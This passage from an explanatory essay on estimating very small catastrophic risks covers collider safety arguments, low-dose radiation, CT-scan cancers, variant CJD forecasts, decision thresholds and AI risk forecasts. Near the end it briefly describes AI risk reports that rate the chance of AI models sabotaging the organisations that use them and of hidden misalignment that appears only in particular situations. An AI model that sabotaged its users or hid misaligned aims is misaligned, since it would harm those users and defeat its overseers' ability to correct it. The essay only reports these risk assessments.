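|---|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound | 999 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |
| The argument is flawed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |

The total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the second row. If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the expected toll rises from 8 deaths to about 8,000. If the report's figure were ten times lower, the total would fall by less than 0.1%, while doubling the chance of a flaw would double the total.

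The correction matters only when the reported probability is very low. With the same two numbers for error, a reported chance of 10% becomes 9.99%. Ord and colleagues considered the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported. They replied that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin estimated from how fast the Earth was cooling that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. In 1954 American weapons designers understood the physics of the Castle Bravo nuclear test but left out of their model a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons, and the bomb produced 15. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program gave results in imperial units to another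 that was written for metric ones.

### Where the last two numbers come from

To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other work. A study of medical papers estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if all journals faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The actual retraction rate was about 6 in 100,000. Another study found errors in 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

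If the chance of catastrophe given a flaw stays at one in 1,000, the actual retraction rate gives about 500 expected deaths and the 11% rate gives 880,000. Neither rate comes from safety reports on possible catastrophes, whose authors may check their work more carefully or be more anxious to reach a reassuring answer.

The probability that a calculation is flawed and the probability of catastrophe if it is flawed are also linked, because both depend on what counts as a flaw. If every rounding error counts, flaws are common but rarely mean that a catastrophe was missed, whereas mistakes that overturn the conclusion are rarer and more dangerous. An analyst who bases the first probability on a count of small slips and the second on a guess about fatal mistakes will exaggerate the risk.

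The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is the harder number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea of its value. It depends on what other reasons there are to expect or rule out the catastrophe. For example, a flaw in a proof that dropping a pencil is safe wouldn't be a reason to fear dropping one, because nobody knows of any way a pencil could destroy the world.

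People sometimes make such numbers up. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos examined whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They found strong reasons to think it couldn't, but mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and gave no figure for it. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that calculations had put the risk at slightly less than three in a million. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) reports asking Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about this figure. Bethe thought Compton had invented it and that it was far too high.

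Ord and colleagues applied their formula to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

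If one argument is wrong, a second can still limit the risk. The collider's safety report gave three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If they were stable and neutral, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

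If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail one time in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both fail is one in 1,000, the risk is back to one in a billion. But if the second argument fails half the time that the first does, perhaps because both rely on the same theory, the risk is one in 2 million. Butler and Finelli found this problem with separately written versions of a program.

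According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the safety report's two authors, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40 at a conference. Nobody could defend putting the chance that the arguments are wrong anywhere near that low, so that chance would make up almost all of any realistic estimate.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance they are wrong and a report's risk estimate of one in a billion should stand. The remaining 10% chance that they are right still makes the risk about one in 10 million, or 800 expected deaths among 8 billion people.

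### Multiplying a reassuring bound by everyone alive

An earlier collider had already provoked a dispute about what a tiny probability means. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people worried that it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could convert the entire Earth into matter like itself if it existed in a certain form.

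Two groups of physicists, one reporting to Brookhaven and the other at CERN, gave theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. They also pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars show no sign of turning into strange matter. The CERN group used the evidence from stars to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten years was below 2 in 100 million. It called this bound "safe and stringent".

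Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bound by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 deaths. The same multiplication turns the other published bounds into very different tolls:

| Bound | Chance of catastrophe over ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven group, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN group, main bound | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
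| CERN group, slow destruction of the Earth | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven group, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| The same, in the group's first draft | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |

In that first draft, the Brookhaven group wrote that even the last of these bounds left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the claim after Kent criticised it. He argued that politicians would never have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and that a 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

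Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent was asking whether the bound would be reassuring without relying on current theory, and for that purpose it makes sense to suppose that the risk is as high as the bound allows. De Rujula would have been right if Kent had offered 120 as a forecast, but Kent stressed that a bound isn't an estimate and that on current theory the risk is exactly zero.

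The bounds were also weaker than they looked. The Brookhaven group's figures correspond to a risk at which cosmic rays would have made, on average, one dangerous strangelet on the Moon during its lifetime. At that level of risk, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is poor evidence against it. Reducing this chance to 5%, as in the rule of three, would require an average of three strangelets, which would triple the most cautious bound to 180,000 deaths.

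Kent later guessed how the physicists became so confident. If the collider were nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, the Moon would have been exposed to at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets, and its chance of surviving them all would be e^−10,000, or practically zero. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a high risk. But if the collider's risk were one in 10,000, the Moon would have been exposed to about one dangerous strangelet and would have had a good chance of surviving.

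Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the CERN group's argument. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which they say would easily overshadow its bound of 2 in a billion a year on the risk of disaster. This comparison leaves out the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Possible flaws would add more than the bound only if that chance were at least one in 1.5 million a year, which may be true but can't be inferred from the error rate alone.

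In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the original argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, a bound 2,000 times lower than the CERN group's, so fixing the flaw did not reveal a greater danger.

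*The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, observes that the press did not return to the story when the errors in the safety papers emerged. Kent, one of the critics, also made a mistake. The published version of his paper accidentally doubled the Brookhaven group's most cautious bound, and he corrected it in 2015.

### Half a chest X-ray for a billion people

Kent multiplied a tiny chance of killing everyone by the world's population. In radiation protection, an official body has warned against the same kind of calculation, which multiplies a tiny dose by a huge number of people.

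Radiation doses are measured in sieverts (Sv) or thousandths of a sievert (mSv). According to *Incidence and Mortality Life-Attributable Risks for Patients Subjected to Recurrent CT Examinations*, a dose of 100 mSv gives about one adult in 200 a fatal cancer, which is a risk of 5% per sievert. Suppose a billion people each receive 0.01 mSv, about half the dose from a chest X-ray. If harm is proportional to dose, then

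1,000,000,000 people × 0.00001 Sv × 5% per Sv = 500 deaths

If doses below some threshold do no harm, and everyone's dose is below it, the answer is zero.

No study could tell these answers apart. If a fifth of the billion would die of cancer anyway, chance alone would typically move the number of cancer deaths by about 13,000 in either direction, 25 times the predicted effect. In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the radiation scientist David Brenner describes the same difficulty. About 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so researchers have to look for a very small increase in an already very large number of cases.

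In its 2007 recommendations, the International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice many countries use in writing their rules, said that nobody should use collective dose to predict the number of cancer deaths from trivial doses to large populations. Collective dose is the sum of everyone's individual doses, here 10,000 person-sieverts, and the commission regards it as a tool for comparing ways of protecting people. For setting safety rules, however, the commission kept the assumption that risk is proportional to dose.

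The case that harm is proportional to dose starts from high doses, where the harm is clear. Radiation damages DNA, and small doses might do the same damage less often. Also, for a threshold to make an extra 0.01 mSv harmless, it would have to lie above the roughly 3 mSv a year that Americans already receive from natural sources.

Opponents point to the lack of observed harm. Reason's *Needlessly Strict Federal Rules on Radiation Exposure Are Stalling Nuclear Power Development* (2025) describes an Idaho National Laboratory report that found studies have generally not shown significant harm from less than 100 mSv received slowly. The report also cites cells' ability to repair themselves as a reason to expect a threshold. The evidence on repair gives that view some support, but the lack of significant results at very low doses is weak evidence, because the studies would miss the predicted effect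 even if it were real.

Someone unsure which model is right can combine them with Ord and colleagues' formula. An even chance that harm is proportional to dose gives 250 expected deaths, and a 10% chance gives 50. The estimate is zero only for someone certain that there is a threshold. In the collider case, doubt about the argument could multiply the expected deaths by 1,000. Here doubt lowers the estimate, and giving both models equal weight only halves it. The commission is right to warn against announcing that 500 people will die, but its warning doesn't give an official a reason to treat the expected harm as zero.

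### Cancers from CT scans

CT scans, which build detailed images from many X-rays, give much larger doses. Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, estimated that the 93 million scans performed in the United States in 2023 would eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or one for every 900 scans. Continued scanning at that rate could account for about 5% of new cancers.

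They calculated the doses to 18 organs in about 121,000 actual scans, scaled the results up to the whole country, and applied risk models based mainly on survivors of the atomic bombs in Japan. An abdominal scan of a woman in her fifties gave her colon about 25 milligrays (for X-rays, numerically the same as millisieverts). The clearest evidence of harm is from doses above about 100 millisieverts, so the projection extends the line downwards by a factor of about four, compared with 10,000 for the example of 0.01 millisieverts.

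The study's 90% uncertainty range of 96,400 to 109,500 cancers looks too narrow. The limits for women aged 50 to 59 are more than 20% from the central estimate in either direction, while those for the total are only 6% or 7% away. You would expect roughly this difference if errors for different groups were independent and partly cancelled out. But the groups share some assumptions, including that a low dose does less harm per unit than a high dose, by a factor of 1.5 with a range of 1.1 to 2.3. If that factor applied in full to every cancer, varying it alone across its range would put the total anywhere from about 67,000 to 140,000.

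Smith-Bindman and colleagues also varied their inputs one at a time and got totals from 79,900 to 126,600, but in every case they assumed that small doses cause cancer.

An earlier study had projected 29,000 cancers from scans in 2007. Both studies used the same risk models, so they assumed the same relation between dose and harm. The new total is 3.5 times as high because the inputs changed. Americans now have more scans, many examinations scan the same area more than once, and better data gave higher dose estimates.

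In *CT scanning and questions about benefit versus risk*, McCollough and Millman (2025) replied that the study assumes CT scans cause cancer and offers no direct evidence that any patient got cancer from one. They also objected that the risk models describe people with normal life expectancies, whereas many patients are too ill to live long enough to develop cancer from a scan. In one study, only half of the patients who had multiple scans were alive two years later.

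Smith-Bindman and colleagues partly allowed for this by excluding scans in the last year of life, about a tenth of the total, but acknowledged that shorter lives could still make their figure too high. If half of the patients projected to develop cancer would die of something else first, about 51,000 cancers would remain. That is a substantial reduction, but only the objection about cause could reduce the toll to zero.

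Studies of children who had CT scans provide some direct evidence on whether the radiation causes cancer. *Balancing patients' benefits and risks in computed tomography*, a European Society of Radiology viewpoint, cites studies which suggest that one or two in 10,000 of these children develop a leukaemia or lymphoma from the radiation within about 12 years. It notes that children who need scans may already have had a higher risk of cancer. The studies make a threshold above typical CT doses less likely, at least in children, but can't confirm a total made up mostly of cancers in adults.

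McCollough and Millman also describe the added risk, about 0.1% for a typical body scan, as small beside the benefits. The 0.1% risk per scan and the national total of 103,000 cancers express the same estimate in different ways. The risk per scan is more useful for an injured patient, who can compare it with the benefit of being scanned. In one study of blunt injuries, CT was associated with a fall in the death rate from 22.6% to 14.1%. The national total is more useful to a health service looking for scans it could do without. McCollough's institution receives a research grant from Siemens Healthineers, which makes CT scanners, though she declared the grant unrelated to this work.

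### The American review of radiation rules

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the proportional model, which regulators call "linear no-threshold". He also told it to reconsider the rule that companies must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits.

The commission published its proposal on 15 July 2026. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the proposal would keep the linear model, because the evidence doesn't support a dose below which radiation is safe, but would abolish ALARA. Companies would instead have to take stricter precautions as workers' doses approached the limits. McDermott's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the Energy Department has already stopped using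 ALARA. The commission took comments until 31 August, and the rule could take effect early in 2027.

The legal limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year, and someone who lives within a few miles of a nuclear plant receives about 0.001 mSv. On the linear model, a year at the lower dose would cause 0.05 deaths among a million people, and a year at the limit would cause 50. Much of the effect of dropping ALARA therefore depends on whether companies let doses rise toward the limit. The commission expects its other standards and normal industry practice to prevent such a rise. It also told McDermott that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects. That is true of observed effects but hard to reconcile with a model in which every dose carries some risk.

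### How many people would die from infected beef?

Most of the cancers caused by the 2023 scans may not appear for decades, so nobody can yet compare the projection with a count. Forecasters faced a similar delay in the 1990s, when people in Britain began to die of variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (variant CJD), a fatal brain disease caught from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Most of that outbreak's outcome is now known, so those forecasts can be checked.

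In 2000 a team including the epidemiologist Roy Anderson projected a final British toll of between 63 and 136,000. Anderson later told Prospect magazine that no one had known how infectious the meat was or how long the disease took to appear. A long incubation period would mean that the first deaths were the start of a large epidemic.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose everyone who will get the disease was infected at the same time, and 100 of them have died after ten years. Let the incubation period be lognormal, with the relative spread that later researchers found. Ignoring deaths from other causes, the final toll depends on the typical incubation period as follows:

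| Median incubation period | Share who have died after ten years | Final toll |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 26% | 390 |
| 15 years | 7% | 1,400 |
| 20 years | 0.6% | 16,000 |
| 25 years | 0.05% | 210,000 |

Roughly doubling the incubation period multiplies the toll by more than 500, although the number of deaths so far is the same in every row. The shape of the curve also matters, because the first few deaths come from its extreme lower end.

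More data quickly narrowed the range. FoodNavigator's *vCJD research uncovers new findings* (2003) reports that the worst case had fallen from 50,000 to 540 in two years, with a best estimate of 40 further cases and an incubation period of about 12.6 years. The paper on that research, *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, gave a best estimate of 100 and a worst case of 2,600 when it also used a survey that checked stored appendix tissue for signs of infection.

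*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) puts the United Kingdom's death toll at 178. The last patient died in 2016. The range published in 2000 included this number, but its upper end was more than 700 times the actual toll. A 2010 model predicted 390 further cases, with a 95% interval of 84 to 3,000, partly because it allowed for infection from many carriers without symptoms. Fewer than ten have occurred so far.

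Some doubt remains about the form of the calculation. Surveys found abnormal protein in about one appendix in 2,000 to 4,000, which would mean 17,000 to 33,000 carriers in a population of 66 million. If all of them eventually fell ill, the toll would be about 100 to 200 times the present one. But some of the abnormal samples were taken before BSE appeared or came from people born after the food supply was safe, so it isn't clear what the surveys detected.

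Nearly all known patients had a genetic variant found in about 40% of the population, and the disease may take much longer to appear in everyone else. Roberts and colleagues expect 2.7 more cases, with a 48% chance of none. When they replaced the lognormal incubation curve with a heavier-tailed one, the expected number rose to 6.6. Their plausible worst case is 65 more cases.

Their model may be somewhat optimistic. When they fitted it only to cases up to 2006, it predicted about seven more by 2023 among people with the common variant, but there were 18. If the forecast of 2.7 cases is too low by the same factor, the corrected figure would be about 7.

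## When is so uncertain an estimate good enough to act on?

The British government had to decide what to do about beef and donated blood long before anyone knew how many people variant CJD would kill. Officials in that position don't need the exact toll. They need to know whether it is above or below the level at which a precaution is just worth its cost, which economists call the break-even value. If a precaution removes a known share of a risk, then

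break-even toll = yearly cost / (share of risk removed × value of preventing one death)

Righetti estimates 2,000 deaths a year from epidemics caused by lone attackers without further help from AI, with a 90% interval of 146 to 35,000. Suppose society would pay $10 million to prevent one death, similar to the figures American government agencies use. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would then break even if the risk were 20 deaths a year. The low end of the interval is about seven times that, so the precaution is worth buying even though the high end is 240 times the low end.

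A precaution that halves the risk for $10 billion a year breaks even at 2,000 deaths, exactly the central estimate. It is equally likely to cost more or less than it saves, so the estimate is not enough to decide whether to adopt it.

A wider interval can make a decision easier if it also moves entirely to one side of the break-even point. Righetti estimates that if AI helped attackers find new viruses as well as make and release them, the toll would be 50,000 deaths a year, with an interval of 3,000 to 984,000. The $10 billion precaution would then be worth its cost anywhere in that interval.

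Uncertainty about how well the precaution works matters as much as uncertainty about the risk. If the $100 million measure removes only 5% of the risk instead of half, its break-even toll rises from 20 to 200, which is within the baseline interval.

An official who acts strictly on expected value would buy the $10 billion precaution even at the baseline. Righetti's estimate of 2,000 is a median, and the mean implied by his interval is about 8,000, four times the break-even toll. But nearly half of that mean comes from tolls above 35,000, which he gives about a one in 20 chance. The case for the expensive precaution therefore depends heavily on the part of the distribution with the least evidence.

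### What would better information be worth?

Learning the true toll is worth money only if it might change what the official does. An official who would buy the $10 billion precaution on the strength of the mean would regret it if the true toll turned out to be below 2,000. Averaging the savings from avoiding that mistake over all the possible tolls gives the most that anyone should pay for the information. The table assumes a lognormal distribution with a median of 2,000 and a mean of 8,000:

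| Yearly cost of halving the risk | Break-even toll | Chance that the true toll is higher | Most that knowing the true toll could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20 | 99.7% | $100,000 a year |
| $10 billion | 2,000 | 50% | $3 billion a year |
| $40 billion | 8,000 | 20% | $24 billion a year |

Information is most valuable when the break-even toll is close to the mean, because the official then has almost no reason to prefer either option. Even a perfect study would hardly be worth commissioning for the cheap precaution.

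A real study would be worth less than these amounts, because it would narrow the range without revealing the true toll.

### Ranking without knowing the toll

An official choosing between two precautions against the same attack may not need to know the death toll. If one precaution halves the attackers' chance of success in the laboratory and the other cuts the chance of spread by a fifth, the first prevents two and a half times as many deaths. This holds whether the toll is 146 or 35,000, because the unknown factors multiply both sides of the comparison and cancel.

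Errors don't cancel when the official compares different hazards. Suppose one hazard is estimated to cause 10,000 deaths a year and another 1,000, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. With no other information, there is a 76% chance that the hazard with the larger estimate is actually larger. If the standard deviation is a factor of three, the chance is 93%.

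Errors that affect every estimate alike do less damage to a ranking than to the estimates themselves. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey of 272 AI experts, in which participants could see the group's answers and revise their own. The experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes within five years. They ranked dangerous capabilities and competition between developers among the five risks with the most severe expected harm. If the experts exaggerated every estimate by the same factor, the ranking would still be right, and a government could use it to decide where to start, but not how much to spend.

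### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

When an agency chooses the hazard with the highest estimate, that estimate tends to be too high. Suppose an agency studies 20 hazards that each actually kill 100 people a year, and its estimates are typically too high or too low by a factor of ten. The highest of the 20 estimates will usually be around 7,000. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the agency has picked the one with the largest upward error. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, and recommended correcting all the estimates with a prior before comparing them.

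Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case in a 2011 essay on why donors shouldn't take expected-value estimates literally. He was answering people whose rough calculations led them to favour charities with a small chance of an enormous effect. He argued that a rough calculation is weak evidence, so it should change a person's existing beliefs only a little.

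On a logarithmic scale the correction is a weighted average:

adjusted estimate = prior + w × (raw estimate − prior)

w = (spread of the prior)² / ((spread of the prior)² + (error of the estimate)²)

Here each quantity is a logarithm, and the spread and error are standard deviations. Suppose hazards of some kind typically kill 100 people a year, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, and an analyst calculates 10,000 for a new one:

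| Typical error of the estimate | Weight on the estimate (w) | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 3 | 0.81 | 4,300 | 7,000 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 3,800 |
| Factor of 100 | 0.2 | 250 | 2,100 |
| No estimate at all | 0 | 100 | 1,400 |

The median falls by a factor of 17 between the top row and the third, but the mean falls by only about a factor of three. A poor estimate leaves the analyst close to the prior but also very uncertain, and that uncertainty keeps the mean from falling as far. Quoting only the medians therefore exaggerates how much shrinkage lowers expected harm.

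The $100 million precaution breaks even at a toll of 20, well below even the median of 250. The $10 billion precaution, which breaks even at 2,000, is not worth its price at the median and is barely worth it at the mean.

The weight w is also the elasticity of the adjusted median with respect to the raw estimate. When the error is a factor of 100, doubling the raw estimate raises the adjusted median by only 15%. But the elasticity with respect to the centre of the prior is then 0.8, so the adjusted median depends mostly on a number that the analyst may have chosen with little evidence. If the prior were centred on one death instead of 100, the adjusted median would be about 6, too low to justify even the cheap precaution.

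A hazard without precedent has no obvious source for a prior. An analyst could collect past warnings, such as the early projections for variant CJD and the fears about colliders, and see how many people died, but would still have to decide which warnings to include. Shrinking an estimate toward a prior can also count the same information twice. Righetti based several of his inputs on the rates of past plots and natural epidemics, so his estimate already includes some of what a prior would add.

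The correction also raises reassuring estimates, so an official who shrinks only the alarming ones is also making a mistake. With the same prior and an error of a factor of ten, a calculated toll of one death a year becomes ten.

### Ignoring very small chances

Some philosophers would go further and treat a small enough probability as zero. The best-known reason comes from "Pascal's Mugging", a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a vast reward the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can always promise a reward so large that someone who strictly follows expected value would give him the wallet anyway.

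Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off would stop this. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed a cut-off of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, because he thought such a man doesn't fear that risk. Bradley Monton, in a 2019 paper, defends ignoring tiny probabilities partly because each person lives only once. Someone who keeps making sacrifices for minuscule chances of huge benefits will most likely die without getting any of them. That reason is weaker for a government, which deals with thousands of small risks and will see some of them happen. It still applies to extinction, which can happen only once.

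Hayden Wilkinson, in a 2022 defence of what philosophers call fanaticism, argues that refusing such gambles has a price too. Here is a simplified version. Suppose you would always accept half the chance of success in order to save three times as many people. Start with saving one person for certain. After 20 such trades you have a chance of about one in a million of saving 3.5 billion people. To avoid ending up there, you have to refuse one of the trades, although it offers the same terms as the ones before it. (Wilkinson's own argument needs only a very slight fall in the chance at each step, with a large enough gain.)

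A probability cut-off also makes an estimate of harm more sensitive. Suppose an official ignores any event with a yearly chance below one in 10 million. An event that would kill all 8 billion people alive counts as about 800 expected deaths if its chance is one in 9.9 million, and as none if its chance is one in 10.1 million. No evidence could distinguish those two chances. Above the cut-off, the estimate changes in proportion to the probability (an elasticity of one), but at the cut-off, an arbitrarily small drop in the probability reduces the estimate from about 800 deaths to zero.

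The result also depends on how the official groups the risks, which Petra Kosonen has examined in several papers. In the earlier example, each of 100,000 potential attackers has a one-in-10-million chance of attacking in a given year. An official who assessed each person separately, with a cut-off of one in a million, would ignore them all, though together they carry out an attack about once a century. The length of the period matters too, because each person's chance of attacking over a century is about one in 100,000, which is above the cut-off.

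A defender of cut-offs can reply that a cut-off should apply to the total chance of all outcomes at least as bad as a given one. Then nobody can make a risk disappear by dividing it into narrower outcomes, each too unlikely to count. But the official still has to choose how many years and how many separate decisions to consider together.

Buffon's cut-off wouldn't rule out Righetti's baseline, a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic (about 1 in 670), but it could rule out precautions considered one at a time. A measure that cuts the risk by a hundredth of its present level lowers the yearly chance by about 1 in 67,000, so an official using Buffon's rule would reject it. The official would also reject each of a hundred such measures considered separately, even if together they would eliminate the risk.

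### The case against using such forecasts in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on published estimates of the chance of extinction from AI. They write that a state owes people an explanation when it restricts what they may do, and that a forecaster's number doesn't provide one. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and accept that companies may find them helpful.

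They consider how someone might justify a number to a sceptic. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid hits the Earth, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size with frequency. We have no comparable theory for AI, so only personal judgement is left, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a chance so low that it looks like zero on the published graph.

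Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whom to believe either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they answered different questions, the better forecaster would need roughly 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring higher under one common scoring rule, and roughly a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody could detect this kind of exaggeration.

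That argument is too strong for exaggeration at the level of 1%. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect their scores almost equally, and about 100,000 questions would be enough to tell them apart. If every question concerned an event with a chance below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. The argument is much stronger for the smallest chances. Suppose a forecaster gives a chance of 1 in 10,000 to events that really happen once in a million. By the rule of three, they could make 30,000 such forecasts, with none of the events happening, before there was clear evidence that their estimate was too high.

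Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to work on it, and those who fear it may be more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor add that uncertain forecasters do best to report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty for calling something impossible if it then happens. In fact, forecasters get the best expected score under this rule by reporting the mean of their beliefs, which is also what an estimate of expected harm requires.

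Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against policies that would do a lot of harm, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt many people who stand to gain from those models. A government that justified such restrictions by a 3% chance of extinction would need to defend a figure close to 3%. For the $100 million precaution against lone attackers, it would only need to show that the expected toll is above 20 deaths a year. If such an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, its yearly chance would have to be above one in 125,000, and a minister could explain the reasons for believing that without endorsing anyone's forecast. Doing nothing also relies on a judgement about probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor implicitly accept when they say that governments rightly don't worry much about alien invasions.

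Righetti defends explicit numbers on different grounds. He argues that writing down each factor shows which premises experts disagree about and how uncertain they are. He cites two analyses of nuclear terrorism, by Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, that used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions. Because both wrote out their assumptions, readers can find the ones that account for the difference. Explicit numbers also showed that Righetti's reviewers disagreed with him mainly about the effect of AI rather than today's risk, which would have stayed hidden if everyone had written "moderate risk".

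This benefit doesn't depend on the total being accurate, so SaferAI's researchers don't contradict themselves when they publish totals and advise against using them for decisions. Righetti reports a common view among specialists that assessments of terrorism should be "semi-quantitative", because attacks are too rare for assessors to rely on the numbers alone.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

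In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared two kinds of limit a company can set for a model. A risk threshold is the amount of risk the company decides in advance is too much, such as a given increase in the yearly chance of some harm. A capability threshold is an ability, such as guiding a novice through making a virus, that the model must not have without stronger safeguards.

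They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because risk is what people care about, but too hard to check reliably. They recommend setting a risk threshold, using it to work out a capability threshold, and then basing decisions mainly on the capability threshold. They also think regulators have a better claim than companies to decide what risk is acceptable.

For example, in the AI scenario of Righetti's model, the expected deaths caused by science graduates each year are about 198,000 multiplied by the share of them who succeed in the laboratory. If a company accepts at most 5,000 expected deaths a year from this group, that share must stay below 2.5%. This limit assumes Righetti's intent rate of 0.06 per million. It would be 15% at a rate of 0.01 per million and 1.5% at 0.1.

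The capability threshold is therefore as uncertain as the risk estimate it is based on. Its advantage is that the company makes the uncertain judgement once, before it has a finished model that it wants to sell, and afterwards only has to measure something a trial can test. The trial still has to be large enough, because one with 50 people in each group could hardly distinguish a success rate of 2.5% from 1%.

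When a rule compares estimated harm directly with a limit, a small difference in the estimate can change the result. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths in his AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, and notes that this would meet OpenAI's $100 billion definition of "severe harm". His reviewers' medians imply 6,000 additional deaths, or about $50 billion, which would not meet it, yet the two estimates' intervals overlap almost completely. The result also depends on whether the limit refers to average yearly damage or to the damage from one event. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would do far more than $100 billion of damage, however unlikely it was.

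Capability thresholds are easier to check, but companies can rewrite them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the 2026 version commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months and also sets safety goals that are not firm commitments. By August 2026 Anthropic had revised the new policy's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he no longer takes such documents literally. He expects the company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

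### What does a "very low" risk mean?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 rates four kinds of catastrophic risk in words. The risk that AI models sabotage the organisations that use them is "very low but not negligible", and so is the risk that individuals or small groups use AI models to make known types of chemical or biological weapon. The risk from automated research is "very low", and the risk from novel weapons is "low", with substantial uncertainty.

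Many people would call an annual chance of one in 100,000 "very low", and would say the same of one in 1,000. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, the first chance means 1,000 expected deaths a year and the second means 100,000. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change deals with this ambiguity by attaching numbers to its phrases, so that "very unlikely" means at most 10%. But its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", includes everything from 1% down to zero, so even a defined scale may not distinguish the probabilities that matter most for rare disasters.

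Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 comes closer to a calculation. Its section on misalignment, meaning roughly that a model acts on aims its developers would reject, defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm that remains after safeguards. As Mowshowitz sets out, it divides most of this risk into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Each part is a product:

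probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

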